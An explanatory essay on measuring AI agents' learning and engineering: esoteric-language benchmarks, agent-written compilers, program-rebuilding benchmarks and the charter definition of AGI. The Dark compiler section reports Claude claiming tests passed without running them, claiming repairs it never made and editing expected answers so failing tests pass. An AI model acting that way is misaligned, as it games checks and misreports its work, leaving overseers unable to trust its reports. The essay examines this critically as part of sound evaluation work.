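| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

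GPT-5.4 xhigh solved at most five Brainfuck problems in the first study and 79 in this one. Its low score in the first study depended heavily on the harness, as with the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and did not show the limit of what the model could do.

Access to tools can't be the whole explanation, because coding agents had done only about twice as well as prompted models in the results on the original *EsoLang-Bench* page. OpenAI's Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck. The June agents also had firm instructions to test thoroughly and to use all three submissions before moving on. Those instructions may have helped, and so may a stronger model.

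The six agents' scores span only 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary programming test that uses real bug reports from public Python projects, compared with 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scores higher than Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but far lower on the esoteric languages. However, the study's list of settings gives the identifier of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so the lowest score in the table may not be Kimi K2.5's.

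### Programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck themselves. They ran the printed code and corrected the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the agents' instructions did not suggest it.

A simplified version of such a generator might begin like this:

```
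position = 0

def go(cell):
    global position
    step = cell - position
    position = cell
    return ">" * step + "<" * -step

def add_into(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"
```

The first function tracks the pointer's position and calculates how far to move it. The second generates code that adds one cell's value to another and empties the original cell. Starting from cell 0, `add_into(3, 7)` gives `>>>[->>>>+<<<<]`. The agent no longer has to count arrows, and it can reuse the function hundreds of times once the function works.

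Opus 4.6 turned to this method at the fourth problem, which asks for the sum of any two integers. Its first submission, a 1,884-character Brainfuck program, failed, but its second, a 24,500-character program produced by a Python generator, passed. The paper gives two accounts of the failure. In the main text, Opus wrote the first program by hand, but in a transcript excerpt it had already started on a generator, whose first version could not handle large or negative numbers. In both accounts, Opus ended up storing each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for the sign. It kept the resulting library for the rest of the session.

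To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write the esoteric code directly. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents also lost their command line, so some of the fall may come from losing its other uses, such as running scripts to check answers. The choice of Python was not important. With generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 77; with Rust, a stricter language, they solved 55 and 79.

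Sharma and colleagues say on their project page that the agents solved Whitespace and Shakespeare without building a generator. This seems wrong for Whitespace. According to the paper's appendix, before attempting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program that produces Whitespace code. Ordinary editing tools also tend to corrupt Whitespace files. Using a generator helps explain the agents' high scores in a language where every prompted model had scored zero, because a model that struggles to type only spaces and tabs can easily write a Python script that prints them.

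The next experiment tested whether the method could be passed on to three weaker agents. In one version, they received written advice, drawn mainly from Opus's work, to use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. The other version added a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

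| Agent | Brainfuck alone | with advice | with library | Befunge-98 alone | with advice | with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, even though it listed the functions the agents should write. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use the tools but not build them, while Haiku could do neither.

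The Befunge-98 result is odd because the code in that library was only a simulator for running Befunge-98 programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. The simulator may have helped because an agent can edit it to show what the program is doing at each step. If so, GPT-5.4 mini's main difficulty with Befunge-98 was finding its own mistakes.

### Learning or translation

The agents arguably never left their training distribution. They solved the problems in Python, where models already score 100%, and then wrote a converter, which is itself a familiar kind of Python program. On this reading, the June study measured how well an agent can build a small compiler (a program that translates one language into another), and the unfamiliar language was incidental. The library experiment supports this, since a few files of Python made up most of the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck.

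Writing a working generator still requires knowledge of Brainfuck. Its author must understand, for example, that copying a cell empties the original unless the program restores it, and that adding 1 to 255 gives 0. The instructions mentioned both points, but the agent still had to combine them in working code, notice when the code failed and find out why. GPT-5.4 also showed some command of Brainfuck when writing it directly. It solved 29 problems without a generator, nearly six times as many as in the first study.

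A human programmer would very probably write a generator too, as the agents did. People stopped writing most software in machine code decades ago, and it would be sensible for someone with 80 problems to solve in Brainfuck to automate the repetitive parts. Forbidding generators can help show what the agents rely on, but it would be a strange condition in a definition of AGI unless people had to meet it too. Neither study has a human score, so nobody knows how well people would do. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that one author solved most of the problems using the same documentation and an interpreter to check the solutions. Sharma and Chopra take this as proof that the problems are feasible, but say it tells us nothing about a typical programmer.

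The agents did learn something, but they had little to learn because only the language was unfamiliar. In Chollet's terms, the generalisation difficulty is low, because knowledge of Python and a page of instructions already contain most of the solution. The results don't show that a model could solve problems that also required a new method, since it would then have no familiar solution to translate.

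This limited kind of learning is still commercially useful, because many companies have their own configuration formats and small internal languages that appear nowhere on the public internet. A new employee has to learn them from the manual and a colleague's old files, and an agent that can do this by building itself a converter is valuable, whatever we call the process. The test has some construct validity as a measure of that ability, although most internal languages are far easier to use than Brainfuck.

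### Rare languages and awkward languages

The five languages are rare, but models have had the chance to see all of them. The languages have public manuals and sample programs, and hobbyists have long published tools that turn ordinary code into Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra counted projects by topic label on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 684,596 for Python and 2,028 for Brainfuck, about 340 times fewer. Still, 2,028 projects contain far more Brainfuck than any beginner has read. In the follow-up, Sharma and colleagues "do not claim formal distributional novelty" and describe the languages only as much rarer than mainstream ones.

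The languages are also deliberately awkward, which makes it hard to tell what a low score means. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the strange syntax makes the problems difficult even with full documentation, and they call this the more important of two reasons the benchmark is hard. Yet they attribute the gap mainly to scarce training data, arguing that difficulty alone can't explain scores near zero because models do well on very hard mathematics. This argument isn't convincing, because a mathematician who can prove deep theorems may still lose count halfway through a line of 500 arrows.

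Their own project counts also fit the scarcity explanation badly. They group Befunge-98 with the better-represented languages and Whitespace with the rarest, yet Befunge-98 has 86 projects and Whitespace has 125. In the first study, models did best in Befunge-98 and worst in Whitespace. In the June study, Sonnet scored 70% in Shakespeare, which has 11 projects, and 15% in Brainfuck, which has by far the most of the four. If scarcity were the main obstacle, these rankings should be roughly reversed. The length and fragility of the programs seem to matter more, at least for agents that can read a manual and run their code.

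Separating the effects of unfamiliarity and strange design requires languages that are unfamiliar but sensibly designed. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) uses Cangjie, a practical language with little public code. Its agent learns Cangjie while working, by reading the documentation and running small experiments. It did much better than models given extra training on the language or models that only looked up relevant passages. The paper tested only Cangjie, and the method depends on good documentation and helpful error messages.

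A language can also be easy to learn because it resembles one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested models on four other obscure languages, including Pyth, an extremely terse relative of Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than they found in their own study. They attribute the gain to Pyth's similarity to Python, which would make it another case of translation.

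A simple experiment could measure how much familiarity contributes. The tester would keep Brainfuck's eight commands but shuffle their symbols at random before each session, so that a full stop might move the pointer and a plus sign might print. The language would be just as awkward, but memorised Brainfuck would be useless or even misleading. An agent with a generator would have to change only eight characters in its Python code, so the shuffle should hardly affect it. An agent writing by hand might do much worse, and the size of the drop would show how much it had relied on memory.

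### Newly invented languages

CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) comes closest to a test with a language that no model has seen. Its author invented a language with 22 characters and has kept it private. The model gets no manual, only the permitted symbols, one sample program with its output, and a simple problem. It has 50 attempts to work out the language by running code. In one task, the sample prints the powers of two and the model has to print the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

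The test has six tasks, with five versions of each. A correct answer earns 100 points on the first attempt and two fewer for each further attempt, so a model that learns quickly scores higher. This is close to Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, although, as in ARC-AGI-3, reasoning between attempts does not lower the score. Nine of the first 16 models solved exactly a sixth of the problems. A model would get that result by solving only the first task, which requires no knowledge of the language.

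Those models were from 2025 and lacked the file editing and reusable code that made such a difference in June 2026. A current agent could keep notes on what each symbol does and write its own simulator, so the early scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Repeated use also increases the risk that models will be trained on the test. Whenever someone tests a commercial model, the company that runs it receives the sample programs and all the experiments, and the author has to trust the company not to train on them.

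Unlike *EsoBench*, which makes a model discover the rules, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives the model the rules and tests whether it follows them. The test uses a tiny version of C, a widely used language, with a formal statement of what each instruction does. The testers can then change the rules while leaving the programs looking the same, or replace the familiar keywords with new symbols. If the plus sign now means subtraction, a model that follows the rules will answer 2 for 5 + 3, while one that relies on prior knowledge will answer 8. The paper concludes that the models of 2025 relied on prior knowledge rather than the stated rules. Changing a rule tests learning better than using a rare language does, because prior knowledge then leads the model to wrong answers. However, the test measures how well models read programs, so its results may not carry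 over to agents that can write and run an interpreter for the new rules.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model entirely on artificial languages, so the researchers know exactly what training data it has seen. A different small random program generates each training sequence, so the model can predict the next symbol only by working out the rules from the symbols so far. These languages are not for writing software. Every new language also comes from the same generator, so a language from a different family would be a harder test.

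None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The June problems would be of little use for testing them, since GPT-5.4 xhigh missed only one problem out of 320. Sharma and Chopra scheduled the first update of their benchmark for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and possibly another language. The candidates they name, such as Malbolge and Piet, are public and even more awkward than Brainfuck, so adding them would make the test harder but not much better at detecting learning. They also plan a private set that may include newly created languages. If those languages are sensibly designed and have clear manuals, and if some human programmers take the same test, a low score will be much easier to interpret.

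## Writing a compiler from scratch

The Python generators that let agents solve Brainfuck problems were small compilers. In February 2026 Anthropic published a far larger example, a C compiler that a team of agents had written in two weeks. Writing a compiler is a severe test of engineering, because one mistake can silently corrupt every program the compiler translates, but it tests learning less well because textbooks and public code explain in detail how to build one.

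### One line through a compiler

A C compiler produces instructions that a processor can run. Take this line, in which `n` is a whole number that cannot be negative:

```
total = n / 2 + 3 * 4;
```

1. The lexer splits the text into ten tokens: `total`, `=`, `n`, `/` and so on, up to the semicolon.
2. The parser arranges the tokens in a tree. The division and the multiplication go below the addition, because C does them first, and the assignment to `total` goes at the top.
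3. The type checker looks up what kind of value each name holds, and finds that `n` can't be negative.
4. The compiler rewrites the tree as a list of simple steps, called an intermediate representation: `a = n / 2`, `b = 3 * 4`, `total = a + b`. Many compilers use a form called static single assignment (SSA), in which each name receives a value only once, so it is easy to trace where a value came from.
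5. The optimiser improves the list. It works out that `b` is always 12, and it replaces the division with a shift, which moves the binary digits of `n` one place to the right. Processors shift faster than they divide.
6. The code generator chooses instructions and decides which register (a storage slot in the processor) holds each value. On an ARM chip with `n` in register x0, two instructions are enough: `lsr x1, x0, #1` and `add x1, x1, #12`.
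7. The assembler turns each instruction into a number (the first becomes D341FC01 in hexadecimal), and the linker joins the result to the rest of the program.

The source language matters mostly in a compiler's early stages, and the processor mostly in the late ones. In the middle stages, a division looks much the same whether the programmer wrote it in C or in a new language. A compiler for a new language can therefore consist largely of parts found in existing compilers.

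### Four tasks that sound alike

Quesma's *CompileBench* tests a useful skill, compiling existing software with an existing compiler, but it doesn't require an agent to write a compiler. The agent gets a Linux terminal and the source code of a project such as curl, a download tool. It has to find missing libraries, choose the right settings and sometimes patch the code. One of the hardest tasks uses source code from 2003, and some agents needed 135 commands to produce one working program.

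Writing a new compiler for a known language is a much bigger job, though the agent can draw on its training data about that language and its existing compilers. If the agent has to learn the language from its specification alone, it has no sample programs to imitate and no other compiler to check its answers against, but it can still use the seven stages above.

Designing a new language is a different kind of task because nobody has defined the correct output. The designer decides which mistakes the language should prevent, what it should make easy to write, and what to give up for those benefits.

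### The Claude C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust. He wanted the compiler to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access.

Each agent worked in a loop on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder so that the others would pick something else. Nobody assigned the work, and agents mostly took the next obvious problem. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept progress notes for later sessions. A few agents had standing roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

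The team produced a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in fees. The agents generated 140 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. That is about 1,400 tokens for every line of the finished compiler, so most of the output must have been reasoning, tool use and discarded drafts. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It could also build the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture test" of GCC, the free compiler that developers normally use to build Linux.

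GCC also served as the reference implementation, an existing program whose correct output can be used to check a new one. When the agents first tried to build the kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agent passed some of those files back to GCC and tried again. When one file in 1,000 is faulty, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten attempts. This method let the agents work on different bugs at the same time. A team writing the first compiler for a new language could not use it, because it depends on a compiler that already works.

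The agents wrote the code unattended, but Carlini spent most of his effort on the environment around them. He found test suites, wrote checking scripts, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to catch them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he set up stricter automatic checks on each change. He cut the test output to a few lines so it would not fill the context window. He also added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on the full set. He specified parts of the design too, including the SSA form.

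The compiler has serious gaps. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and its code for that mode must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's output for that code was over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The programs it compiles are less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but the fixes often broke something else, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

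Those limits change quickly as new models come out. Opus 4.5, the previous version, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that Carlini seemed to have stopped largely on a gut feeling that progress was stalling. Adamczewski was unsure what a bigger budget would have achieved.

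The list of programs the compiler can build is also weaker evidence of generality than it looks. Carlini had assigned agents to get SQLite, Redis and other projects to compile, one project per agent, and the agents debugged the kernel file by file. Because these programs were targets during development, compiling them doesn't show how the compiler handles other C code. A fairer test would have used projects that neither the agents nor Carlini had worked with.

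### Lattner's review

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reviews the published code and its history. Chris Lattner created LLVM, a set of compiler components that much of the industry uses, and Clang, a C compiler built on LLVM. He called Anthropic's compiler a milestone because the agents had kept a consistent architecture across many subsystems. He also compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, before years of refinement.

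Much of the design was familiar to Lattner. The intermediate representation uses concepts from LLVM, down to an instruction called GetElementPtr, and he concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Shared names and structure do not prove translation, since human compiler writers borrow them too, and Lattner says that he learned from GCC when he built Clang. But he also mentions observers who found standard headers and utility code that closely resembled existing versions. Claude had almost certainly been trained on other C compilers, so Carlini's description of the project as a "clean-room" implementation means only that the agents couldn't look anything up while they worked.

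The more revealing mistakes Lattner found were design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C in general. He expected the compiler to do badly on code outside its test suite, and reports in its bug tracker appeared to confirm this.

He also wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." That is a fair description but a weak criticism, because Carlini had asked for compatibility with GCC, not novelty, and a new interpretation of C would have counted as a bug. The experiment provides hardly any evidence about whether the agents could invent, because it gave them little reason to try.

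### A language that few people use

In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Paul Biggar describes a compiler for Dark, a less familiar language he has worked on since 2016. Dark had never had a compiler until Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote one for him over a Christmas break. It worked after a week and was faster and more reliable after two. Biggar thinks writing it himself would have taken two years of full-time work, though he does not consider it ready for production.

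This compiler is in some respects more complete than the C one. For example, it writes finished ARM programs without an outside linker. It could run 13 of the 21 benchmark programs, and on those the compiled code executed 3.9 times as many instructions as equivalent Rust programs. The figure for OCaml, an established language of a similar kind, was 3.3 on the same programs. Biggar counted instructions because the agents running on his computer made timings unreliable.

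Dark's obscurity matters mainly in the early stages of compilation. After that, the agent used standard intermediate forms and optimisations, which Biggar points out undergraduates often build in compiler courses. Claude also consulted the code of GCC and LLVM to solve problems. Biggar was also an unusually good supervisor. He has a doctorate in compiler design, co-wrote a book on SSA, and checked in frequently to correct assumptions and choose between approaches.

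One of his examples shows how easily a test can miss an error. The compiler turned `n / 2` into the same `lsr` shift as in the example above. But Dark's ordinary 64-bit integers can be negative, and for −6 this shift gives 9,223,372,036,854,775,805 instead of −3. The compiler may have established that `n` was positive, but the example comes from a benchmark that only halves positive numbers, so the code would have produced the right answer even without that check.

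This matters more when an agent writes both the program and its tests, as Claude did here. The project has 3,272 tests, but Biggar caught Claude reporting that tests had passed when it had not run them, and claiming 30 repairs when it had made none. Sometimes it made a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. A large number of passing tests is weak evidence if the agent can edit the tests.

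Biggar also tried several long-running loops, such as telling Claude to go through every disabled test and fix the bug behind it. Each loop went well until Claude found a bigger problem, switched to that and never returned to the original task. Carlini's agents kept working for two weeks, probably because his harness started a fresh session after each task and his tests made it harder to add broken code. The two projects may have used different versions of Claude, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

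### A made-up machine

nuprl's *PLBench* puts the novelty at the other end of the compiler. It is a collection of tasks from a programming-languages research group, with eight vetted so far and about 40 planned before release. The easiest is to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly, for an invented virtual machine called ILVM. A harder one asks for a compiler from Mini-Scheme, a small relative of the long-established language Scheme, to ILVM.

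This compiler must be self-hosting, which means it is written in Mini-Scheme and can compile its own source code. No Mini-Scheme compiler exists at the start, so the agent first writes a bootstrap compiler in another language and uses it to compile the real one. The real one then runs on the agent's ILVM interpreter and compiles itself again. An error in any of the three programs can break the other two, and it can be hard to tell which program contains it. ILVM is invented, so the agent has to learn its instructions from the task, but Scheme compilers have been a textbook subject for decades.

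The other tasks include adding memory safety to a C compiler, so that programs can't read or overwrite memory they don't own. The task's author first chose a compiler called tinycc, but found it already had a bounds checker, which made the problem trivial. He switched to a different compiler and left the name of the existing project that had inspired the task out of the instructions. The task also requires a garbage collector, which frees memory the program no longer needs. To check for one, he proposed running a program under a memory limit that it would soon exceed if nothing freed its memory. A test of original work would need to check the result like this, without dictating a method.

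### Rebuilding whole programs

Carlini's compiler is a single data point and can't easily be compared with Biggar's. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives agents 25 programs to rebuild, from small Unix utilities to programming-language interpreters. Agents can run the original program but can't read its code. They also get the documentation and some of the tests, but have no internet access. The new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average.

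The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, in the launch results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, but none completed a large one. When they failed, they typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is a failure under the benchmark's rule but would be good enough for most customers.

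An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600. Adamczewski thinks agents can work for so long because the task is specified so precisely that it is always clear how much remains. He stresses that the estimates of human time are guesses. Before the launch, the hardest targets included Pkl, a language that Apple released in 2024, whose reference implementation has roughly 100,000 lines. The best systems made substantial progress on the hardest task but could not finish it within a billion tokens.

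Epoch AI now runs a harder version for its public leaderboard. It drops the small programs, allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and has agents write each of 15 programs in two languages, usually Go and Ada. The pairing is useful because Ada is much rarer than Go but less awkward than Brainfuck. Scores on this version aren't comparable with the 56% at launch.

The originals are open-source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and concluded that it did not dominate the results, because agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that models had partly memorised. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since the memorised programs may also have been bigger or harder. Comparing memorised and unmemorised programs of similar size would be more convincing.

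*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design with 200 programs, including tinycc, the PHP interpreter and the video tool FFmpeg. In May, none of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any program, and the best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of programs. Within a week, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at two reasoning settings, using C for one and Python for the other.

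The original scores partly reflect how early the agents stopped. The limits of six hours and 1,000 steps left room for sustained engineering, but in 98% of runs the agents submitted their work before reaching either one. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands, wrote nearly all its code in one go and spent 33 cents per program, whereas Opus 4.7 spent $251 on gotree.

A better harness helps a lot here. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into separate sessions for studying the original program, writing the code and comparing the two programs. This harness raised the share of ProgramBench tests passed by Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, from 34.9% to 55.7%. Training the model on similar tasks raised its score to 42.8% without the harness, but only to 56.3% with it. These scores are shares of tests passed, so they don't show how many programs the model finished.

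In another ProgramBench experiment, Yang, Lieret and colleagues made agents write in a different language from the original program, so that they could not reproduce its source code from memory. The two strongest Claude models did worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The Claude models may have been relying on remembered code. But the rule also pushed agents towards Python, which some models may write better, so the experiment does not separate the effect of memory from that of language.

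Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that memory helps less than one might expect, because a model that has seen a program's code may still be unable to reproduce it from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. Vetto is more concerned about the tests, which an AI agent wrote. Several tests may check the same behaviour, so a model can earn credit for it more than once. Vetto's own set of 50 tasks merges such duplicates. Vetto produces tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in finding fault with the originals, but duplicate tests would distort any score based on the share of tests passed.

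None of these scores measures the quality of the code. Among rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of ProgramBench's tests, the median length was 1,173 lines and the median number of files was 3, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Shorter code can be better, but packing a program into a few long files usually makes it harder for someone else to change.

In a newer benchmark, *GameReplica* (2026), the agent must discover more for itself because it rebuilds web games from only the picture on the screen.

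### Learning, sustained engineering and invention

| Case | Is the language new? | Is the method in textbooks? | Is there a reference implementation? | Who wrote the tests? | Would anyone pay for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude C compiler | No | Yes | Yes, GCC | Carlini and the makers of existing test suites | Hardly, since GCC is free and better |
| Dark compiler | Little used, but public | Yes | An older implementation, but no compiler | Mostly Claude | Perhaps Dark's users |
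| PLBench's Mini-Scheme compiler | The target machine is new, the source language mostly familiar | Yes | No, the agent writes the interpreter too | The task's author, with AI help | No |
| MirrorCode | Mostly not | Mostly | Yes, the original program | The original developers and Epoch AI, with AI help | Rarely for the copy, often for the skill |
| ProgramBench | No | Mostly | Yes, the original program | An AI agent that could read the source | Rarely for the copy, often for the skill |

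The last column is the easiest to misread. Companies pay to move old systems into newer languages, and Lattner expects AI to automate much of that work, even though nobody needs a worse version of GCC. A company replacing an old system often still has it running, so agents can query it just as they query the originals in MirrorCode. The benchmark therefore has fair construct validity for this kind of migration, but less for projects in which the customer can't state exactly what the software should do.

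The C compiler is poor evidence of learning because, as the middle columns show, the agents had a familiar language, a textbook method and a working compiler to check against. PLBench's compiler task removes the working compiler and changes the machine, so it is the best evidence of learning among the five, although the method is still standard.

A purer test of learning would use a private language with a changed rule, like the redefined plus sign in the tests of unfamiliar languages. If division rounded up, for example, 7 / 2 would be 4. The right shift that compilers usually use to divide by 2 gives 3, so an agent that used it out of habit would produce a faulty compiler. A correct compiler would have to add 1 before shifting. The tester would supply a clear manual but no reference implementation, keep the tests hidden, and have the same agent write a compiler for a familiar language of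 similar size. The difference between the two results would show how much the agent depended on familiarity.

A new language would make sustained engineering harder to test. The tester could instead take a large program in a familiar language and keep sending change requests after the first version works, such as support for another processor, a revision of the language standard, or a vague bug report from a user. The score would depend on how many old features each change broke and how much it cost to make. Towards the end, Carlini's agents struggled to make changes without breaking old features. Rebuilding a fixed program tests only part of sustained engineering, because the specification never changes.

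Invention is harder to test. Lattner writes, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist," but a tester can still specify an outcome that existing ideas don't achieve. For a compiler, the outcome could be correct code that runs faster than the best output of GCC and LLVM on programs the agent has never seen. An agent might succeed by tuning known techniques, so specialists would have to examine its method and check whether anyone had published it before.

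Even this would not work for designing a language, because a language can be fast and still miserable to use. The tester would need programmers to learn the agent's language and an established one, write the same programs in both, and change those programs months later. Counting their mistakes would be slow and expensive, but it would test the design itself, which none of the five cases in the table does.

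## AGI as outperforming people at most paid work

Companies would pay for the engineering skill behind the C compiler whether or not the agents learned anything new while writing it. Work-based definitions of AGI likewise count what a system gets done, regardless of how it learned to do it. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which applies the term to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

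OpenAI has also described AGI more loosely. A court filing by OpenAI (2025) described it as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning work, and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Altman's (2026) *Our principles* repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity but does not define AGI. Only the charter's wording is specific enough to test, and even that depends on how one reads each phrase.

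### The charter phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system finishes an assigned task by itself, or that it works out what needs doing and carries on for months without a manager. An agent that prepares a company's tax return overnight, but only when someone tells it to, is autonomous in the first, weaker sense.

"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. A system that handles insurance claims better than the typical clerk may be worse than the best one. It is also unclear whether performance includes cost. Many employers would prefer a slightly worse report at a hundredth of the price. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing the work "as well or better", so a system could qualify by equalling people.

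"Most" could mean 51% of the work or nearly all of it. People would have much more left to do if machines could do 51% than if they could do 95%. The charter also gives no unit for measuring the share.

"Economically valuable work" could include every paid occupation, from nursing to roofing, or only work at a computer. Fortune's paraphrase narrows it to "cognitive tasks". Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that Elon Musk used a similar limit in early September 2026, when he said AI should be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. He meant every task that doesn't require changing the physical world by hand.

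Because the charter uses the plural "systems", thousands of specialised programs, each excellent at one job, might together meet its definition by outperforming people at most work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day. The institute argues that this AI would not have general intelligence, because it might be unable to transfer what it learned in one area to another. The charter's wording does not require this ability.

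### Measuring the share of work

*Task coverage* is the share of a stated set of work tasks that a system can do to a stated standard. This share can depend heavily on whether we count kinds of task or hours of work. For example, a small economy might have 100 kinds of task and 1,000 hours of work a week.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, accounts and programming | 60 | 300 | $50 | $15,000 |
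| Managing people and negotiating | 15 | 200 | $80 | $16,000 |
| Care, cleaning and construction | 25 | 500 | $18 | $9,000 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** | | **$40,000** |

Suppose a system can do everything in the top row and nothing else. Its coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

| Unit | Coverage of all work | Coverage without physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60% | 80% |
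| Hours | 30% | 60% |
| Wages | 37.5% | 48.4% |

If "most" means more than half, the system qualifies as AGI when work is measured by number of tasks but not when it is measured by wages, whether or not physical work is included. When work is measured by hours, the system qualifies only if physical work is excluded.

The number of tasks is the easiest measure to manipulate. Splitting "prepare the accounts" into ten smaller tasks could raise a system's coverage of all work from 60% to 63% without improving the system. Counting hours avoids most of this problem but gives an hour of surgery the same weight as an hour of sweeping. Wages best match the phrase "economically valuable", but they also depend on bargaining power, and they exclude a parent's care for a child at home while including the same care by a nursery worker.

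### From tasks to jobs

A system that can do most tasks may still be unable to do a single whole job. If ten jobs have ten tasks each, a system that can do eight tasks in every job covers 80% of the tasks but can't do any of the jobs completely. A system that can do every task in five of the jobs and none in the others covers only 50% of the tasks, but it can do five whole jobs.

Occasional errors widen the gap between doing single steps well and completing a whole job. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing the job without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

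Now let the system check each step before going on. If it catches 80% of its mistakes and tries once more each time, with the same 95% chance of success, the chance that a step ends up right is

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.988

Over 20 steps, that gives a 79% chance of an error-free job. The result depends heavily on how good the checks are, even if we assume that they never reject correct work:

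| Mistakes caught | Each step right | Whole job right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If a system always gets 19 steps right and always fails the other one, its average is still 95%, but it never completes the job. If all its mistakes fall in 5% of jobs, perhaps those with illegible documents, it completes the other 95%. A system that averages 95% per step could therefore complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of its jobs. Checking also helps less when the system has misunderstood the instructions, because it will probably misunderstand them again when it checks.

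By the same arithmetic, an employee who got each step right 95% of the time and never checked anything would finish only 36% of jobs without an error. People do better by checking their work and asking colleagues, and many of the mistakes they miss do no harm. But if a person has to check the machine's work, the employer still pays for that person's time and the system is less autonomous.

Task coverage can also understate a technology's effect on a job. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. He concludes that measures of human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting how useful a system will be. Booking websites, for instance, took work from travel agents even though they can't do most of what an agent does.

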